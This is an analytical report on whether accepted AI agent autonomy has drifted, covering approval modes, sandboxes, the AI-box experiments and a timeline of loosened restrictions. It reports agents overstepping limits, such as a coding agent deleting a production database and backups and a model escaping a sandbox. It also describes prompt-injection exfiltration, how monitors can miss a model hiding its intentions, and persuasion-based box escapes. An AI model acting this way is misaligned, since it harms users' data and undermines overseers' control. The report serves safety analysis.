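# Is the accepted level of AI autonomy drifting? Internet access, code execution, permissions and human sign-off in deployed AI

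## What does it mean for standards of AI autonomy to drift?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, browsing the web or sending messages. A chatbot without tools can only return text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent's autonomy is how much it does without a person directing or approving each step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, not of a model, since the same model can have a lot of it in one product and almost none in another, depending on the settings and how closely the user watches.

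Agents now search the internet, run programs on their users' computers, log in to company accounts and work for long stretches without anybody approving individual actions. Such arrangements are ordinary today, though some earlier writers on AI safety called them reckless. The standard may have slipped without anybody deciding that it should, because people merely grew used to these arrangements. Alternatively, people may have learned from experience that the arrangements were safe enough and relaxed a precaution they no longer needed.

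### Permissions, sign-off and sandboxes

A permission lets an agent take a kind of action, such as editing files or using an account. Human sign-off is a person's approval of an action before it takes effect, and auto-approve is any setting that lets the agent act without asking for that approval. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Manual mode requires a person's approval before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system). In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead of the person. The bypassPermissions mode removes the prompts and nearly all of the checks. Both auto mode and bypassPermissions count as auto-approve, but auto mode has more safeguards against mistakes.

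A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what an agent's actions can affect, whether or not anyone approved them. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, describes sandboxing and approval as separate controls. The user can set the sandbox to read-only, allow edits within one project folder, or switch it off. The approval policy sets whether Codex asks for approval before running any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never. An agent that never asks but works in a restrictive sandbox may be able to do less harm than one that asks every time and has its user's full access.

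Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might do harm. The agent may be overeager and go further than its user would have approved in order to finish the job. It may misjudge what an action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. It may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice. Or it may fall for a prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads lead it to act against its user's wishes. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an agent that answers someone's overnight email. A message from an attacker leads the agent to look for bank statements in the inbox and send them out. OpenAI adds that the risk grows as agents gain access to more sensitive data and take on longer tasks.

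### One bug, four levels of autonomy

Suppose a developer at a small online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug: some customers receive two charges for one order.

At the lowest level, the agent can only suggest text and cannot delete or send anything itself. It proposes ten changed lines, and the developer decides whether to copy them into the program. A plausible fix may still open a security hole or double the charges for a different group of customers, but only if the developer, the shop's automated tests and any colleague who reviews the change all miss the mistake.

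Now the developer lets the agent run commands, approving each one first. A mistake can damage whatever the developer's account can reach on that machine, including unsaved work, other projects and stored passwords. One person can stop it before any harm occurs, if they read and understand the request. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, describe this arrangement in Amazon's coding agent. When they asked Kiro to fix a failing test, it stopped before running the tests, again before editing the source file, and again before rerunning the tests. Over a one-week sample, Kiro users approved 97.1% of requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure cannot show how many people were reading them. Still, people pay less attention after approving many requests that are nearly all harmless, a decline called approval fatigue.

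Next the developer lets the agent run all commands without asking, still on the one machine and without internet access. The range of possible damage is about the same as before, but the agent no longer pauses for approval. If it deletes the wrong folder, the folder is gone before the developer notices. A developer who is watching can interrupt. Version control, which stores earlier copies of the code, can undo most bad edits, though it cannot recover files it never stored. A sandbox can confine the damage to the project folder, and an automated reviewer can approve or refuse commands in the developer's place. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that in a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. An AI reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex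 found a safer route in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The OpenAI team warns that the reviewer sees only requests to leave the sandbox, so a model that was hiding its intentions could act inside it unobserved.

Finally, the developer gives the agent internet access and the credentials for the shop's live systems. It can now read the payment provider's documentation, look at real orders and deploy its own fix. A mistake can wipe customer records, charge real cards or publish a secret key. Prompt injection also becomes much more serious, because the agent reads pages written by strangers while it has access to valuable data and a way to send it out. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another that attempted to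 change the structure of a live database.

PocketOS, a small software company, fared worse. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relays founder Jer Crane's account of how, on April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in, so any safeguard had to be in place beforehand. Crane emphasized the systems around the model more than the model itself, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway's interface let one call erase a storage volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach from one environment into another.

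Each of these four levels looks like a small step up from the one below it. A developer who has watched an agent run five hundred commands without trouble isn't being very bold if they stop checking the next one, and often that command will be fine.

### Drift and justified updating

The baseline is the level of autonomy or risk that people treat as normal at a given time and use to judge the next step. The developer in the example judges internet access against an agent that already runs commands without asking for approval. Granting the same access would look like a much bigger step if the baseline were an agent that only suggests text.

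Standards of AI autonomy drift when the accepted level shifts through habit, pressure or uneventful repetition, without matching evidence of safety. If people relax a restriction because relevant evidence shows that the risk is lower, or better controlled, than they had thought, that is justified updating.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how departures from a safety standard become accepted. It argues that AI is especially prone to drift because it has no mature safety standard, so whatever the industry currently does becomes the baseline. It says companies should treat past successful deployments as "precedent rather than proof". The programmer Simon Willison, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, relays the security researcher Johann Rehberger's argument that organizations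 skip human oversight because "it worked last time" and mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security.

Whether a change counts as drift or justified updating doesn't depend on how it turns out. A company may drop a safeguard out of impatience and be lucky, or test with care and still have an accident. People can sincerely believe they are being safe while their standards drift, which is part of why they find the drift hard to notice. The original restriction may also have been a guess made before anybody had data, and justified updating allows for that.

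It is tempting to settle the matter by measuring whether autonomy has gone up. That does not work. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. Anthropic's researchers see in this "a steady accumulation of trust". Someone who had learned over hundreds of sessions where the agent is reliable would produce that curve. So would someone whom hundreds of uneventful sessions had lulled. In terms of probability, an observation favors one explanation only to the extent that it is likelier under that explanation than under its rival, and here

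P(autonomy rises | drift) / P(autonomy rises | justified updating) ≈ 1,

which leaves the odds between them roughly where they were.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, and it is evidence against simple inattention. But experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in auto-approve may come from people changing a setting they never liked.

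### Three tests

The two explanations do differ in what they predict about the order of events, and about whether the baseline ever moves back. That yields three questions to put to any loosening:

1. Did new safety evidence come before the loosening?
2. Did people act on warning signs?
3. Do restrictions return when the evidence worsens?

Evidence counts under the first question only if it concerns the permission at issue. A good record of fixing bugs in a sandbox is weak evidence about what the same agent will do with a production database. It also matters what the evidence compares. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that before the change, staff and outside firms tested the system by attacking it, and a study compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers, who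 caught far fewer dangerous commands. Gathering evidence before loosening a permission is what we would expect from justified updating.

The baseline, however, was an average user clicking through prompts. Anthropic's engineers had earlier reported that the classifier, which the company has since strengthened, missed 17% of a small set of 52 real overeager actions. They wrote that the switch was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. By the time of the change, a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting in bypassPermissions mode. The tests showed an improvement over what people were doing by then, which had already shifted, so whether this case passes depends on which baseline is used.

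When standards drift, people treat warning signs, such as accidents, near misses and attacks that succeed in testing, as risks they have already accepted. Under justified updating, they respond by investigating, narrowing a permission or adding a check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey questioned each developer only once, so although the result looks like drift, it doesn't show whether anyone became more or less careful after hearing of an incident.

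Drifting standards are least likely to pass the test of whether restrictions return when the evidence worsens, because permissions are harder to remove than to add. Claude Code restores a restriction on a small scale when its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Auto mode then pauses, and the program goes back to asking the user. A company or an industry would pass by doing something comparable after an accident or a bad test result. It need not bring back the same restriction. After PocketOS, for example, separate backups and a confirmation step at the cloud provider would have done more good than a developer watching the screen. Nobody can apply this test where the evidence has never worsened.

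### Practice, opinion and written rules

The phrase "accepted level of autonomy" conflates what people do, what they consider acceptable and what written rules allow. These can change independently, and each of the three tests may give a different result for each one.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The same percentage were very or extremely concerned about agents having excessive permissions. These developers appear to have accepted a high level of autonomy if judged by their approvals, but not if judged by their worries. Wu and colleagues also note that an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers asked which levels of autonomy they would accept, not how much they granted to the agents they already used.

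Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide on permission requests. Their decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They drew the firmest boundaries around sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions. Salerno and colleagues caution designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since a person may keep approving out of fatigue. For the same reason, a rise in approvals over time may not mean that people's standards have changed.

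Written rules can differ from one another, because a product often permits more than its maker advises. In auto mode, the classifier blocks production deployments and the mass deletion of cloud storage by default, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The same product offers bypassPermissions to anyone who starts it with the right option. Giri and Raina of Amazon call Kiro's equivalent setting risky for production work, yet 13.4% of the sessions in their sample began with it switched on. Other companies involved may also give different advice from the maker. Crane said that his use of an agent at PocketOS was squarely within what Railway, the provider whose systems erased his data, had been encouraging its customers to do.

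## Was there ever an agreed rule against giving AI internet access and tools?

The obvious starting point for judging whether standards have drifted is an old idea in AI safety, which was to keep a powerful AI off the internet, give it no tools and let only a few careful people talk to it. There is little sign that AI companies ever agreed to this. People argued over the idea for about twenty years before companies began connecting language models to the web. Some researchers developed it, others attacked it, and some onlookers assumed that anyone building a powerful AI would follow it. Most of the discussion concerned machines far more capable than the ones companies first connected.

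### The AI box

*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a mailing-list post, presents the idea as a dialogue. One person proposes keeping the AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel of communication to its original programmers, so that it can't get out until the programmers are convinced it is safe. The other answers that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, which thinks faster and better than people, would talk the programmers into releasing it. The first person can't imagine any argument that would make the programmers do that, since they can always say no.

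Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tested this by playing the AI himself. Another person played the gatekeeper, and the two talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. Yudkowsky promised to pay the gatekeeper $10 if he failed to get out in the first game and $20 in the second. The games took place in March and July 2002, and both gatekeepers released him.

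After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including dropping out of character, provided they keep talking. The person playing the AI may not offer money or any other real reward, and gets no credit for tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI. Neither player may reveal what was said. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he thought outsiders who read the conversation would tell themselves it wouldn't have worked on them.

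Yudkowsky was arguing against the belief that a person who has firmly decided to say no cannot be talked out of it. Two releases count against that belief, and a real transhuman AI would presumably be more persuasive than he was. They are much weaker evidence of how often a box would fail, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". *AI Boxing*, a wiki page on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate, lists five games with Yudkowsky as the AI and 26 with Justin Corwin, and says the two got out in many but not all of them. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him, whereas Corwin approached his own. Without transcripts, nobody outside the games can tell whether the gatekeepers gave way to something a real AI could exploit or to some quirk of the game. Yudkowsky's later post *shut up and do the impossible* quotes some of the doubters, one of whom proposed typing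 "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages, which the rules forbid but a real gatekeeper could do.

Some researchers went on to propose better ways to box an AI, but their proposals didn't bind anyone who builds AI. Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* collects measures from two papers, *Thinking inside the box* by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and *Leakproofing the Singularity* by Roman Yampolskiy. They include physical isolation with no control over machinery, limits on what the AI can receive and send, periodic resets of its memory, and a simulated world in which bad intentions would show first. Another is the "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. A chatbot without tools is roughly an oracle, though it talks to the general public rather than a few trained gatekeepers. Bostrom and others recommended containment only as a supplement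 to giving the AI the right goals.

### Tegmark's list

The best-known statement that there had been a rule came much later. In April 2023, a month after OpenAI announced plugins that would let ChatGPT browse the web, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay for TIME, compared the public response to AI with that of people who ignore an approaching asteroid. He offered a summary of "conventional past wisdom" on how to avoid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster and faster with ever fewer people involved. It had four items:

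- Don't teach a powerful AI to code, because that helps it improve itself.
- Don't connect it to the internet. It should learn only the minimum it needs to help people, and not how to manipulate them or gain power.
- Don't give it a public API, an interface through which outside programmers can build it into their own software, because malicious people could use it too.
- Don't start an arms race, because that rewards speed over safety.

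Tegmark wrote that the industry had broken all four. He believed the companies' leaders had the best intentions and blamed commercial and geopolitical pressure, which no company could resist alone. In this report's terms, he was describing drift through pressure, if there was a standard to drift from.

The essay is weak evidence of an agreed rule. Tegmark gives no source for the list and says only that a summary of the past wisdom "might start like this". It is one researcher's reconstruction, written after all four things had happened. Parts of the list have clear precedents. The box proposals were all about isolating the AI, and a public API would defeat any plan to let only the programmers talk to it. But neither the 2002 dialogue nor the Alignment Forum's list of boxing measures includes a ban on teaching AI to code.

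The list also changed a little as it spread. The actor George Takei shared it in his newsletter, in *Four Don’t Dos That We Already Did With AI*, and said that people had already done every item. Tegmark had written about "powerful AI", but Takei described him as warning against giving ChatGPT a public API. The slip is understandable, since GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model when Tegmark accused companies of breaking the rules.

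### The prediction that nobody would be so foolish

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that fifteen years earlier, the skeptics' usual reply was that no developer would be "dumb enough" to let an AI act freely. The skeptics expected anyone building an advanced machine intelligence to keep it in a box, with highly trained and suitably paranoid gatekeepers. Yudkowsky and Soares now find that idea quaint. They note that AI companies make every effort to connect their systems to the internet and let them run code, and that Microsoft and Apple are promoting AI that can see people's email, photos and calendars. They say companies do this because an AI that can read email and use the web earns more money than one that can't.

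If Yudkowsky and Soares remember correctly, even people who thought the danger was overblown considered it foolish to leave an AI unconfined, and they were confident partly because they expected everyone else to agree. That is decent evidence of a shared expectation but not of a commitment, because the skeptics were predicting what other people would do, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't name any company that had promised to confine its AI.

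The recollection also comes from one side of the argument, long after the event. One footnote is a reason for some caution. In it, Yudkowsky describes a game in which the gatekeeper stood to lose $20 and win nothing, and paid after losing. In both of the 2002 games, Yudkowsky was the one who stood to pay, so he may have had a later game in mind. The older documents do support his main point. He opened his 2002 post by asking whether the dialogue sounded familiar, and he later agreed to play only against people who were actually advocating a box for transhuman AI, which implies that there were some.

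### Why safety advocates did not campaign for the box

The people most worried about powerful AI were often the strongest critics of confinement as a safety measure. Yudkowsky and Soares say they used to agree with skeptics that burying an AI's computers in a dozen meters of concrete and letting nobody near them would make it harmless. But the AI would then be useless to its builders, who want it to cure diseases and invent things.

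They then imagine that the AI may talk to only one person, Alice, who is supposed to produce miraculous new technology with its help. She will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, because otherwise people could have built the technology without the AI. She is then acting in the world on the AI's behalf. Cleverer gatekeepers don't solve this problem, because any channel that lets the AI be useful also lets it do damage, even if it never persuades anybody to release it.

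The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reacted to the ChatGPT plugins with alarm in *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* (2023), and one commenter on the post blamed safety advocates for making boxing seem like a waste of effort. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky had argued persuasively that boxing would fail, and the optimists eventually agreed and didn't bother with it. The commenter thought it odd for safety advocates to lament the absence of a precaution that none of them had demanded. A strong campaign for boxing might have delayed the plugins by a year or two, or might have changed nothing. Yudkowsky was also criticized in another comment for rejecting every imperfect safeguard, when an imperfect one could still slow things down, reduce the harm or give more warning.

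The year before, one commenter had proposed that developers train an AI on data with no information about people or computers, keep it in a sandbox, and sell the art or games it made. Safety researchers replied that this wouldn't work for the most intelligent systems, which would see through the simulation and break out. According to the same commenter, some of those researchers thought a few months later that the proposal sounded reasonable compared with what the industry was doing.

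An online debate about OpenAI's systems in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, shows the same reluctance. One participant argued that relying on a lack of internet access was dangerous. An AI that could cause a catastrophe with internet access could very likely cause one without it, so a lab that relied on this safeguard might build a system too dangerous to let leak. Another participant, who disagreed about what the companies were planning, had trouble naming anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive boxing, and knew of only a small minority at DeepMind. The first participant then quoted OpenAI's plan for alignment research, in which OpenAI wrote that language models "don't need unrestricted access to the internet" to help with it. The second participant read the passage as a plan to keep models offline during training. Even people who followed the companies closely disagreed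 about whether any of them was relying on keeping its AI isolated.

Forum comments can't establish what a whole field believed, but they make it hard to maintain that safety advocates set a clear rule against internet access and the industry then broke it. Critics who considered isolation inadequate could still think it reckless to connect AI to the web. The participant who warned against relying on isolation also objected to WebGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to answer questions by browsing. This person argued that training with direct internet access encourages a system to act on its own, and that supervision becomes very difficult when its actions have permanent side effects.

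### Which AI systems did the standard cover?

Whether companies departed from the older standard depends on which machines it covered. The 2002 dialogue is explicitly about transhuman AI, and even the critic of the box concedes that it might hold something less intelligent than a person. On that reading, connecting GPT-4 to the web in 2023 went against nothing the box's advocates had asked for, so it was not drift from this starting point.

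Yudkowsky's rules listed concessions that would not count as a win for the AI player, although a real AI "could obviously use" them to get loose. One was an internet connection that can send GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages. Twenty-one years later, OpenAI restricted the browser in its ChatGPT plugins to GET requests as a safety measure. OpenAI said in its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, that the restriction "reduces (but does not eliminate) certain classes of safety risks". Yudkowsky was thinking of a transhuman AI and OpenAI was dealing with GPT-4, so both judgments could be right, and the contrast doesn't necessarily show that standards collapsed.

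Tegmark's list is harder to read as applying only to superhuman AI, because his reasons apply earlier. By the time an AI is superhuman, it is too late to decide not to teach it to code, and in Tegmark's account coding is one of the ways it would have become superhuman. His reason for keeping AI off the internet also concerns what it learns before that point. That reason counts against training on web text at least as much as against live browsing, and language models had been learning from web text for years. An API can also let malicious people do harm with a system of quite modest ability. Tegmark's rules make sense as early precautions for systems that may not yet be dangerous in themselves. If that was the standard, companies were no longer following it by 2023.

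The broadest version of the rule would forbid any language model from accessing the internet. Almost nothing written before 2023 supports it. Takei's newsletter comes closest, but it only retells Tegmark.

Whether there has been drift depends largely on which standard was meant. If it was an early precaution, the three tests apply to every step away from it. If it covered only superhuman AI, the loosening of 2023 needs no defense, and what matters is whether the restriction is imposed once AI becomes superhuman. Nobody defined that threshold or made anyone responsible for announcing that an AI had crossed it. Meanwhile, people build products and working habits around connected systems and expect each new model to do at least what the last one did, so the industry could pass the threshold without anyone deciding to.

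Mowshowitz had a similar worry in 2023. He doubted that plugins made much more possible, since any programmer could already connect GPT-4 to almost anything through the API, but he added that "we could all get into very bad habits this way". His point about the API also shows how a baseline moves, because once companies had broken the third item on Tegmark's list, breaking the second looked like a small change. In the discussion of his post, one person preferred models to fail early, while the stakes were low, so that the public would learn how hard they are to steer. Someone else answered that people might get used to that kind of harm and underestimate the risks, which would be drift rather than justified updating.

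### Do the systems of 2026 fall within it?

Whether current AI systems qualify depends on the wording. None meets the mathematician I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, quoted by Tegmark, as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. The 2002 dialogue describes AI that thinks both faster and better than a human, which the strongest systems do in some fields, including parts of mathematics and programming, but not in others. They come closest to meeting the definition of artificial general intelligence in Tegmark's essay, AI that can learn and perform most of the intellectual tasks people can, "including AI development". AI systems now do much of the work of building AI, though people still direct it.

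The narrow reading is therefore a weaker justification for giving AI internet access and tools than it was in 2023. Its defenders can no longer just say that the box was meant for a kind of machine nobody had, and would have to explain which abilities are still missing and why those are the ones that matter. A box can also fail to hold an AI that is less than transhuman. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a model under test got out of a sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the internet. The uneventful years with GPT-4 and its contemporaries are poor evidence that far more capable systems can safely be given the same access.

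A simple account of drift requires an agreed rule, and none of this evidence shows there was one. But accepted practice could still have drifted, because a baseline can form without agreement. Companies' own restrictions can serve as that baseline, and they are easier to date than opinions on a forum. For instance, when OpenAI first let ChatGPT run code, it blocked that code from accessing the internet. OpenAI acknowledged that this made the feature less useful and called it "the right initial tradeoff".

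## Which restrictions were loosened, and what reasons were given each time?

AI companies set limits on their own products and then relaxed many of them, one launch at a time. One such limit was OpenAI's decision in 2023 to block internet access for the code ChatGPT ran. The companies usually explained each change at the time. Sometimes they cited evidence from the previous step, and sometimes they described only how useful the new capability would be, which is a good reason to want it but doesn't show that it is safe.

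| Date and product | What the AI could newly do | Safeguards | Risk the maker acknowledged | Reason for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021: OpenAI's WebGPT | Search and read the live web | Only searches and existing links, no forms | More capable models might exploit web access | Current answers with sources people can check |
| March 2023: ChatGPT plugins | Browse, run Python code and use other companies' services | Read-only browser, code kept offline, small first group of users | Prompt injection, fraudulent email, misuse of data | Demand from users, and learning from a gradual release |
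| October 2024: Claude's computer use | Operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard | Misuse detection, and advice to isolate the agent | Prompt injection, and higher stakes with later models | Usefulness, and finding problems while models were weaker |
| 2025: Claude Code and Codex | Edit files and run commands on a developer's computer | Approval prompts in Claude Code, mainly a sandbox in Codex | Damage outside the project, and anything involving the network | Faster work with fewer interruptions |
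| Early 2026: OpenClaw | Act through a person's mail, files and chat accounts | Mostly settings chosen by the owner | Prompt injection | Usefulness |
| March–April 2026: auto mode and Auto-review | Take actions that used to need human sign-off | A second AI reviews them | The reviewer misses some dangerous actions | People were approving almost everything or turning the prompts off |
| August–November 2026: auto mode as the default | The same, unless the user chooses otherwise | More blocked actions, and a return to prompts after repeated blocks | The reviewer does not eliminate risk | Better test results than ordinary users, and more finished work |

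### Reading the web

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the live web and citing what it found. They warned that if the model could fill in forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if nobody demonstrated this to the model, it might stumble on it, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that scores well, would then probably make it more common.

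The WebGPT paper judged the risk of giving the model web access to be very low. WebGPT could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links, so it had no direct way to edit anything. A capable enough system might get around that limit, but WebGPT seemed far below that level. The paper proposed that as later models become more capable, the "burden of proof of safety" for giving them web access should increase, even during training. It also suggested tripwire tests to catch a model early if it began to exploit its access.

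This was a research team's opinion and didn't bind OpenAI. But it is a better standard for judging what followed than anything in the old debate about AI boxing, because it came from a developer and concerned ordinary language models. The WebGPT team had no earlier step of its own to learn from, and it asked for a stronger safety case for a more capable system.

Fifteen months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced browsing for ChatGPT, which by then could run on the much more capable GPT-4. The browser kept the read-only limit that had made WebGPT look so safe, and OpenAI excluded "transactional" operations such as submitting forms. But the same launch gave ChatGPT another way to act on the world, through plugins for services from Expedia, Instacart, Klarna and other companies. OpenAI mentioned booking flights and ordering food as uses. It called plugins a "safety-first method"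 of connecting models to the outside world. That claim has some merit, since users chose which plugins to turn on and each plugin offered a documented list of operations, unlike a browser that can submit any form on any website.

OpenAI said it went ahead with plugins because users had been asking for them since ChatGPT came out, other developers were experimenting with similar ideas, and a gradual release would let the company study real use. It cited WebGPT and research systems from other labs as inspiration, because a model that can read the web can discuss more things, but it did not report how safely WebGPT had behaved.

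OpenAI had gathered new evidence, though. Its red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, found that plugins without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injections, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse information. OpenAI said it was using these findings to design restrictions and had decided to release plugins gradually because of them. This went beyond an appeal to usefulness, but the findings were evidence of danger, and OpenAI published no results showing how well the finished safeguards worked. By the WebGPT team's standard, such results would have been the most important evidence for the launch.

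### Using the whole computer

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped limiting Claude to the list of operations. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes how an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked at screenshots, moved a cursor, clicked and typed. Developers had previously built special tools to suit the models, but Claude could now try to use almost any program made for people.

Unlike the WebGPT team, Anthropic kept the model off the internet while training it in this skill, "for safety reasons". It also built systems to detect misuse and, with a US election approaching, nudged Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites. It acknowledged that a screenshot might contain a prompt injection. Willison (2024) quotes its advice that developers run Claude in a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the real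 one), limit its access to sensitive data and restrict it to the web domains it needed. Developers were also supposed to keep a person involved in sensitive tasks. These recommended precautions were serious, but developers could ignore them.

Anthropic's main safety argument was that it was better to introduce computer use with this model, and start dealing with the problems "before the stakes are too high", than to add it for the first time to a more dangerous one. Anthropic grades its models by how dangerous they could be, and it had checked that computer use left this one at AI Safety Level 2, below the levels reserved for models that present catastrophic risks. This is a version of the argument for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages so that each stage supplies evidence for the next.

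The evidence behind the release of Claude's computer use feature was about the model's abilities and included no record from plugins or other earlier tools. Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer use on which people generally score 70–75%. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another session, it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic's launch announcement called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and said the company was releasing it early to get feedback from developers.

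A skeptic could object that this argument nearly always favors releasing now, because today's model is nearly always weaker than the next one. The safety levels partly answer this objection by limiting the argument to models that need only Level 2 safeguards. Once models pass that level, low ability no longer justifies the access, and the justification has to come from what people have learned in the meantime. Anthropic promised to keep evaluating its safeguards but named no finding that would lead it to withdraw the feature.

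### Coding agents in 2025

Claude Code, which Anthropic launched in 2025, originally required approval before every file edit and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) later described this default as "purposefully conservative" and safe. Users who found it tiresome could approve categories of commands in advance or turn off the prompts.

OpenAI relied more on the sandbox. It released its Codex command-line agent on April 16, 2025 (Willison, 2025, *openai/codex*). OpenAI's introduction promoted full auto-approval as "safe + secure" because Codex would have no network access and would work inside one directory. It included a sample command for creating a to-do list app in full-auto mode.

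In April a user had to request that mode. By late August, about four months later, OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025) described something very similar as the default. In the new Auto mode, Codex could read files, make edits and run commands in the working directory without asking, and needed approval only to go outside the directory or use the network. OpenAI called this "a powerful default", which is a claim about usefulness.

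OpenAI's argument that fewer prompts would be tolerable rested on the design of the sandbox, not on what agents had done since April, so it did not depend on Codex behaving well. However, the sandbox doesn't protect the project folder, and somebody has to check that the sandbox works.

The same design preserved much of the restriction from 2023. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that Codex ran on a user's computer in mid-2026 still had no network access unless the user changed a line in a settings file. The cloud version could download the software it needed during setup, but then worked offline unless the user allowed otherwise. The system removed passwords and other secrets before the agent started work. OpenAI had turned web search on by default in January 2026, but the search used a stored index of pages that OpenAI maintained, which reduced exposure to prompt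 injection compared with live browsing. OpenAI still told users not to trust the results.

### Settings with "dangerous" in the name

Claude Code has an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions", which turns off its permission prompts. Codex has "danger-full-access", which removes the sandbox, and "dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox", which removes both the sandbox and the approvals. The latter has the alias "yolo", for "you only live once". OpenAI marks it as an elevated risk in its documentation and does not recommend it.

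Companies don't usually give a feature a name like that if they think experience has shown it to be safe, and their own practices suggest they meant the warning. In March 2026 Anthropic called skipping permissions "unsafe in most situations". It tells people to use the mode only in isolated environments without internet access, and on Linux and macOS Claude Code generally won't start in it from an administrator account. In auto mode, the classifier's default rules also block Claude from launching another agent with the option switched on. OpenAI said that when it runs Codex internally, it requires the sandbox and does not give the agent open-ended access to the internet, which rules out the full-access mode it offers customers.

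The makers shipped these settings while saying they were dangerous, so justified updating can't be the explanation if it means the makers had concluded that unrestricted agents were safe. Offering such a setting isn't necessarily reckless, because the danger depends on where the agent runs. OpenAI suggests full access for people who run Codex inside a container, a sealed-off environment that can replace the sandbox. Some people need this option, and a frightening name is a reasonable way to discourage everyone else.

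The name may not discourage users for long. The first time someone opens an interactive session with bypassPermissions available, Claude Code shows a warning and asks them to accept responsibility for what happens. Once they accept, it skips the warning in later sessions. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in this mode. That was a large change in practice, though Anthropic's stated opinion of the mode had barely changed.

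Later in 2026, Anthropic added a setting called "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS". The earlier option, despite its name, had kept a few checks, including a prompt before commands that would delete a critical location such as the user's home directory. The new setting removes that prompt too. Anthropic advises using it only in an isolated environment "whose contents you can afford to lose". It justifies the change by pointing to this isolation, and does not claim that agents no longer delete such locations by mistake. The words "even more" describe the new danger relative to a baseline that many users already accept.

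Daniel Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about Codex, reports in *Codex CLI v0.147.0* that OpenAI's August release removed the "full-auto" option and introduced "approve-for-me". The new name is milder and makes handing over approval sound like a favor, but it also refers to a different arrangement, in which a reviewing agent decides on requests to leave the sandbox.

### A personal agent with the keys to everything

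Until 2026, the companies that trained the leading models also took most of these steps. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, came from outside those companies. The programmer Peter Steinberger released it under another name in late 2025, and it became popular early the next year. It runs on the user's computer with a model from whichever company the user chooses. Users send it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can give it access to their email, calendar and files and let it run commands. It can also act on a schedule, without a new message.

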